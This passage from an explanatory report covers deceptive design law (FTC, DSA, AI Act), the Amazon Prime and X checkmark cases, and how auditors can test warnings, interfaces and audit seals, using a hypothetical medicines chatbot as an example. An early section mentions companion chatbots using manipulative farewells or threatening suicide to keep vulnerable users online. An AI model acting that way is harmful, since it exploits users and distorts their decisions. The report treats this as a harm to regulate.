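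| Effect | It must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do | No separate proof of harm | A decision the person would not otherwise have made, with significant harm caused or reasonably likely |
| Intent to mislead | Not required | Not required | An effect on behaviour can be enough |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in 1983. Congress added the ban on deceptive practices to the FTC Act in 1938, though Carrier traces the law to the original Act of 1914. The FTC judges an advert by the overall impression it creates, so accurate fine print doesn't necessarily make up for a misleading headline. The chatbot's bad version would be open to a deception claim because "expert answers" could lead a reasonable patient to trust a dose, and the grey line might not correct that impression.

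Article 25 of the DSA sets a broad test but covers only platforms that publish users' content, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot talking privately to one patient. Character marketplaces in companion apps might qualify as platforms, but the private conversations probably wouldn't be covered. The article also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

The AI Act's ban has applied since February 2025 and covers chatbots directly. Despite the word "purposefully" in its text, it can cover tendencies that nobody planned, because it extends to techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, and the act's preamble says that a provider need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add that a system may learn manipulation from its training data or from human feedback. Significant harm is the harder condition to meet. Keeping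 someone online for another 80 seconds would hardly qualify, but threatening suicide to keep a vulnerable user online might.

### Amazon Prime and X's blue checkmark

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription service. According to the FTC, Amazon signed people up without proper consent, partly by making the option to buy without Prime hard to find. Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling took at least six clicks over four pages with 15 options. Amazon employees had named the cancellation process "Iliad" after Homer's long epic.

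The FTC relied on Section 5 and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies to obtain informed consent, provide a simple way to stop recurring charges, and disclose a subscription's terms before collecting billing details. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Act, under which late disclosure is itself a violation, by collecting billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms.

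Amazon settled days later for $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to show a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling easy. Amazon also pays for an independent supervisor to monitor the refunds. The settlement equals roughly three weeks of Amazon's 2024 subscription revenue, which was about $44 billion. The design changes may matter more to future customers than the payment.

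The European Commission issued its first non-compliance decision under the DSA on 5 December 2025. It fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches, including the deceptive design of its blue checkmark. Twitter had given the mark to prominent accounts whose identity it had confirmed. X sold it to anyone who subscribed, without meaningfully checking who they were, but still called the accounts "verified". The Commission noted that the DSA doesn't require platforms to verify users but does forbid them from falsely claiming to have done so. X challenged the decision in court in February 2026.

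X's help pages explained that the mark came with a paid subscription, but users had to look for that explanation, while the misleading symbol appeared beside every post. The case would probably also satisfy the FTC's test, since a badge is a claim that people use to decide whom to believe. The AI Act would not cover it, because the deception didn't come from an AI system. An AI company that displays an audit seal could make the same mistake if the seal suggests a broader check than the auditor carried out.

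The EU may fill some of the gaps with a Digital Fairness Act, meant to address deceptive and addictive design across consumer services. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Companies have no duties under the act yet, because the European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text after the proposal. For now, manipulative farewells in companion apps fall mainly under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Under the Commission's guidance on that directive, continuing to use a service is a consumer decision that a trader can unlawfully distort. A clearer rule would require companion apps to let users end a conversation as easily as they began it.

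## How an auditor can test disclosures and interfaces

Rules about warnings and interfaces help only if someone can check whether companies follow them. An auditor can easily confirm that a notice exists, but finding out whether users see and understand it takes more work.

Two regulators disagreed about whether X explained its blue checkmark transparently. Early in the investigation, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur told the European Commission that X did, since anyone could open the help pages, but advised the Commission to check for itself. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) reports that the Commission followed the path a user would take and found the explanation three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate page away from the timeline where people see the mark. The Commission also cited a survey in which more than half of respondents wrongly thought the mark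 still required proof of identity.

### Four tests and the access they need

| Test | Access the auditor needs | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection against a list | An ordinary account and a list of all live versions | Missing, hidden or false statements | Whether people notice or understand them |
| Counting steps | The same, plus a way to complete both choices | Whether one choice takes more effort | Whether the effort changes anyone's decision |
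| Comprehension test | People like the real users, and the screens they see | Whether people understand the notice | Whether they act on it in daily life |
| Randomised comparison | The live product or a realistic copy, with behaviour data | How much a design changes what people do | Whether the change is good for them |

An auditor can inspect an interface by checking every screen for known faults. A suitable list, in a presentation published by the Dutch consumer authority, ACM (2023), covers designs that burden one choice more than another, remove choices users should have, treat one group worse, hide how they influence people, or create false beliefs. Outsiders can do this without the company's help. DSA Observatory's *Investigation*, from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, reported fake countdown timers on Shein and found that deleting a Facebook account was much harder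 than creating one.

An auditor with access to records can also check claims against them. If the medicines chatbot's maker claims that a warning appears above every answer about a dose, the auditor could draw 250 such answers from the logs and count the warnings. A French researcher tested X's public archive of adverts in a similar way, by searching it for a random sample of 250 adverts that users had seen. Only 58% of them appeared in the search results.

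An auditor can also use records to check whether a label could be true. X told the Commission that people reviewed every application for the checkmark to some degree. The Commission divided the reviewers' likely working hours by the number of applications and got an average of no more than 53 to 79 seconds per application. If the chatbot's screen is labelled "reviewed by pharmacists", and one pharmacist spends ten hours a month on 20,000 answers, the pharmacist has an average of 1.8 seconds for each answer.

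To count steps, the auditor carries out both choices from the same starting point and records the clicks, screens and time. Time matters because a company can slow people down without adding a click. X made users of its advert archive wait 200 seconds for a report, but the European Commission bypassed the delay and got reports in 15 seconds without errors. The auditor can't tell from a count alone whether an extra step is a trap or a useful confirmation box, so they still have to judge which choice deserves protection.

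X objected that the Commission had not tested whether X's design would deceive an average European user. The Commission replied that calling unverified accounts "verified" was plainly deceptive, and that requiring statistical tests in straightforward cases would be disproportionate. That reasoning is sound when an auditor is trying to prove a fault, but an auditor trying to prove that a warning works needs to test it on users.

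### How many users are enough?

In a comprehension test, the auditor shows people the screen and then asks what it meant and what they would do. Suppose a criterion requires that 80% of patients understand that the chatbot's dose could be dangerously wrong. The test uses a sample, so the result comes with a margin of error:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of people tested. If 85 out of 100 people answer correctly, the margin is 7 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%, so an auditor can't tell whether the warning meets the 80% rule. If 340 out of 400 answer correctly, the score is still 85%, but the range narrows to between 81.5% and 88.5%. The whole range is above 80%, so the warning passes.

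The auditor should decide before the test that a warning passes only if the whole range is above 80%. Under that rule, a warning understood by 85% of all patients would pass about a third of the time in a test of 100 people and 78% of the time in a test of 400. A company with a good warning therefore has a reason to pay for the larger test.

An average score can also hide a group that often misunderstands the warning. Suppose a fifth of patients read poorly and only 60% of them understand the warning, compared with 91% of the others. The overall score is still about 85%. With 80 poor readers in a sample of 400, the range for that group would be roughly 49% to 71%, which is clearly too low. The auditor should report such groups separately, especially if they are also more likely to take risky medicines.

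The margin allows for chance but not for a biased test. A company could bias the results by recruiting pharmacy students, its own staff or people who had seen earlier drafts of the warning. Even fairly chosen participants read more carefully than usual if they expect questions. It would be better to recruit from the chatbot's users, give them a realistic task such as asking about a missed pill, and bring up the warning only afterwards.

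The wording of the questions can raise the score too. "Does this notice tell you to check your dose?" practically gives away the answer. Guessing also helps. If people who don't know the answer guess at random, the share who really know it is:

share who know = (score − chance of a lucky guess) ÷ (1 − chance of a lucky guess)

If people who don't know the answer guess at random, a score of 85% on a true-or-false question means that only 70% knew it. With four options, the same score means that 80% knew it. An open question such as "What could happen if you followed this answer?" makes guessing much harder, but someone has to grade the replies. The graders shouldn't know which version of the warning each person saw.

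A company can also repeat the test until it likes the result. If exactly 80% of patients understand a warning, a test of 100 patients will score 85% or higher about 13% of the time. A company that ran five tests and published the best would have about a 50% chance of reporting a score that high. The auditor should therefore register each test before it starts and report all the results.

### Measuring what people do

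Patients may understand a warning and still ignore it. To test this, the company could randomly show half of the patients who ask about doses its usual warning, a small grey line, and the other half a larger one, then compare the share who open the pharmacist's phone number. If the larger warning raised that share from 4% to 5%, the test would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. An auditor would struggle to recruit that many people, so the company has to run the test on its own users and provide the data. The auditor should have access to the raw results and confirm that the software assigned patients at random.

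The choice of outcome matters because a patient who presses "I understand" may only have wanted to close the box. Surveys have limits too. Google's *Unpacking deceptive design* surveyed 12,000 consumers in six European countries about how they experience such designs. A survey can show what annoys people, but it could miss the effect of a design like the mild one in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, which more than doubled sign-ups without making most people angry. An auditor would need to compare that design with a neutral screen to find the effect.

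If a warning concerns serious harm, it would be wrong to withhold it from half the patients just to measure its value. The auditor can compare two plausible warnings instead, and agree in advance to stop the test if one does clearly worse.

Asking a company for the experiments it has already run takes much less work than running new ones. When the Commission asked X, the company replied that it had done no research or randomised testing on how users perceived the checkmark. Yet X had warned in its own risk assessment that some users might mistake the mark for proof of identity. An auditor could reasonably treat identifying a risk without measuring it as a failure in itself.

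### ForHumanity's training requirement

ForHumanity's audit manual includes deceptive design in staff training. Designers, developers, committee members and top managers learn to recognise nudges and deceptive patterns, work out who benefits and who may be harmed, and report problems through the organisation's procedure. The full awareness curriculum, which also covers ethics, disability and excessive trust in automation, takes at least two to three hours a year. The organisation must keep records showing that everyone completed it.

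A training record is not evidence about a subscription screen, even though training may help an engineer notice a bad one. Similarly, under the manual, a company that must document something publicly complies by publishing it and keeping it up to date. None of the six types of evidence is a test with users. An audit firm could presumably substitute a comprehension test, but the manual doesn't call for one.

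Each certification scheme has a separate catalogue of binding criteria, which can demand more than the manual does. A user test would fit ForHumanity's yes-or-no method well. One criterion could read: "The provider shall show, in a registered test of representative users, that at least 80% understand the warning." Without such a test, an auditor can confirm that Carrier's short, plain warning appears on the screen, but not that it informs anyone.

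### What Europe's platform audits found

The yearly audits of large platforms are a practical comparison because both auditors and the European Commission have examined compliance with Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which bans deceptive interfaces.

In the first audit of X, *Independent Audit* (2024), FTI Consulting gave a negative conclusion on Article 25 more than a year before the Commission did, but for a different reason. FTI found that X had no established, detailed or repeatable process for identifying dark patterns, and recommended one that included staff education, focus groups and user feedback. The Commission found that X's checkmark misled people. X could have adopted the whole process FTI recommended, passed the next audit on this point and still kept the checkmark.

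X hired a different firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO's report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), gave no conclusion on the Article 25 ban or nine other provisions, because the Commission was investigating them and BDO had not obtained enough documentation of the reasons. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) traces this practice to guidance from an industry group that includes BDO, and adds that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. BDO didn't need the Commission's evidence to count clicks or ask users what a checkmark meant, though that evidence might well affect a legal conclusion. Auditors who withhold a conclusion should still publish their test results.

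For Meta, the audit and the Commission's view are harder to compare. According to MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles*, Meta's auditor found full compliance with more than 90% of the 54 sub-articles and outright non-compliance with none. Those figures don't show whether Article 25 was among the 54. Lincoln Daily News' *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* reports that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found "confusing and dissuading" dark patterns in the tools for reporting illegal material on Facebook and Instagram. Meta disputed the finding and said it had changed its reporting tools since the law took effect, so the auditor may have examined a different version.

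TikTok's first auditor and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram withheld opinions on how those platforms handled systemic risk, a duty separate from Article 25. The DSA Observatory investigators did raise an Article 25 concern about TikTok, because it gave users limited access to a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. KPMG (2026) noted that Temu and XNXX, which came under the audit duty in 2024, had published no audit report by December 2025.

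The 2024 audit of X and the Commission's decision differ mostly because FTI judged whether X had a process, while the Commission judged what users saw. Companies can also influence the criteria used in audits. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) highlights compliance benchmarks that platforms defined for themselves, and BDO lists developing benchmarks among X's responsibilities. The 2025 audit does not address the disputed provisions because BDO left them out of its scope.

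Access probably mattered less, because anybody could see the checkmark, although FTI reported that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had reduced the evidence in some areas. Having the evidence doesn't guarantee a strict verdict. FTI found that X complied with the duty to provide an advert archive, even though FTI had tried and failed to reach the archive through the programming interface. The Commission cited that failed attempt when it rejected X's reliance on the audit.

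FTI gave X a negative opinion even though X was paying it, so a lack of independence doesn't easily explain the 2024 result. Independence is a more plausible concern in X's later change of auditor. Of the 19 services with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and Albert argues that X chose one it could expect to withhold its opinions. X may have had other reasons, and the law doesn't require it to keep the same auditor. Still, other auditors can see that FTI lost the client after publishing unwelcome findings.

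### Reports and seals as disclosures

An audit report is itself a disclosure, and it can mislead people in the same ways as a warning. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver. In a 1993 study of New Zealand, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to reasonable expectations that auditing standards didn't require auditors to meet, and 16% to auditors performing below the standards. Explaining audits better can correct unreasonable expectations, but closing the rest of the gap requires better standards and better work by auditors.

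A reader could easily put too much trust in the audits of X. BDO states that its report is only for X, the Commission and the national regulator, and that it accepts responsibility to nobody but X unless it agrees otherwise in writing. The law still requires X to publish the report, so users can read it even though BDO tells them not to rely on it.

Both audits also ended in an overall opinion of "negative". FTI gave that opinion because it found failures, while BDO gave it because it could not assess the ten provisions under investigation. Without that problem, BDO would have chosen "positive with comments". Someone who compared only the overall opinions would miss this difference.

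A percentage can be just as unhelpful. If the chatbot's maker met 49 of 54 criteria, it could advertise 91% compliance, even if one of the five unmet criteria required a filter for dangerous doses.

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a company look accountable without addressing the main concerns about it. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced a favourable outside audit. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that the audit had covered one use of the software and had not examined the facial analysis that worried critics. A company can mislead people by advertising an audit's result too broadly, even if the auditor did honest work within a narrow scope.

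A seal leaves even less room for explanation. Suppose the chatbot displays "Independently audited" beside every answer, but the audit covered data protection in version 3 and patients now use version 5. The seal is literally true, but a patient may think somebody has checked the doses. ForHumanity requires companies to follow set standards and include a disclaimer when they use its certification marks. But the disclaimer will protect few patients if they have to click through three screens to find it.

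Auditors should test the seal as they would any other notice. They could show it to 400 patients and ask what they think someone has checked. If a fifth of them say that pharmacists approved the doses, the company should change the wording or remove the seal from answers about doses.

### What a fair public summary must state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Desai adds that buyers need to know who did the work, whether they had the right expertise and what they excluded. The cases above suggest some further items. A fair public summary should state:

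- who carried out the audit, what qualified them, who chose and paid them, and what other business they have with the company
- which product and version they examined, when, and what changes would make the result out of date
- what they left out, including any criterion on which they reached no conclusion, and why
- who wrote the criteria and set the pass marks
- what access they had, what the company refused, and how much assurance the result gives
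- how they tested warnings and choices, on how many users, and with what results
- which failures the company has not fixed, and which serious risks remain
- what the company redacted, and whether the conclusion depends on it

Few patients would read all of this, so the chatbot could show a shorter version with a link to the rest:

"We chose and paid an audit firm, which tested version 5 of this chatbot in March 2027. In its test, 85% of 400 patients understood our warning about doses. The firm did not check whether the chatbot's answers are medically correct. By our own count, about 1 in 400 answers about doses is dangerously wrong."

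The company should test this text on patients too, since some may still take the word "audit" to mean that the answers are safe.
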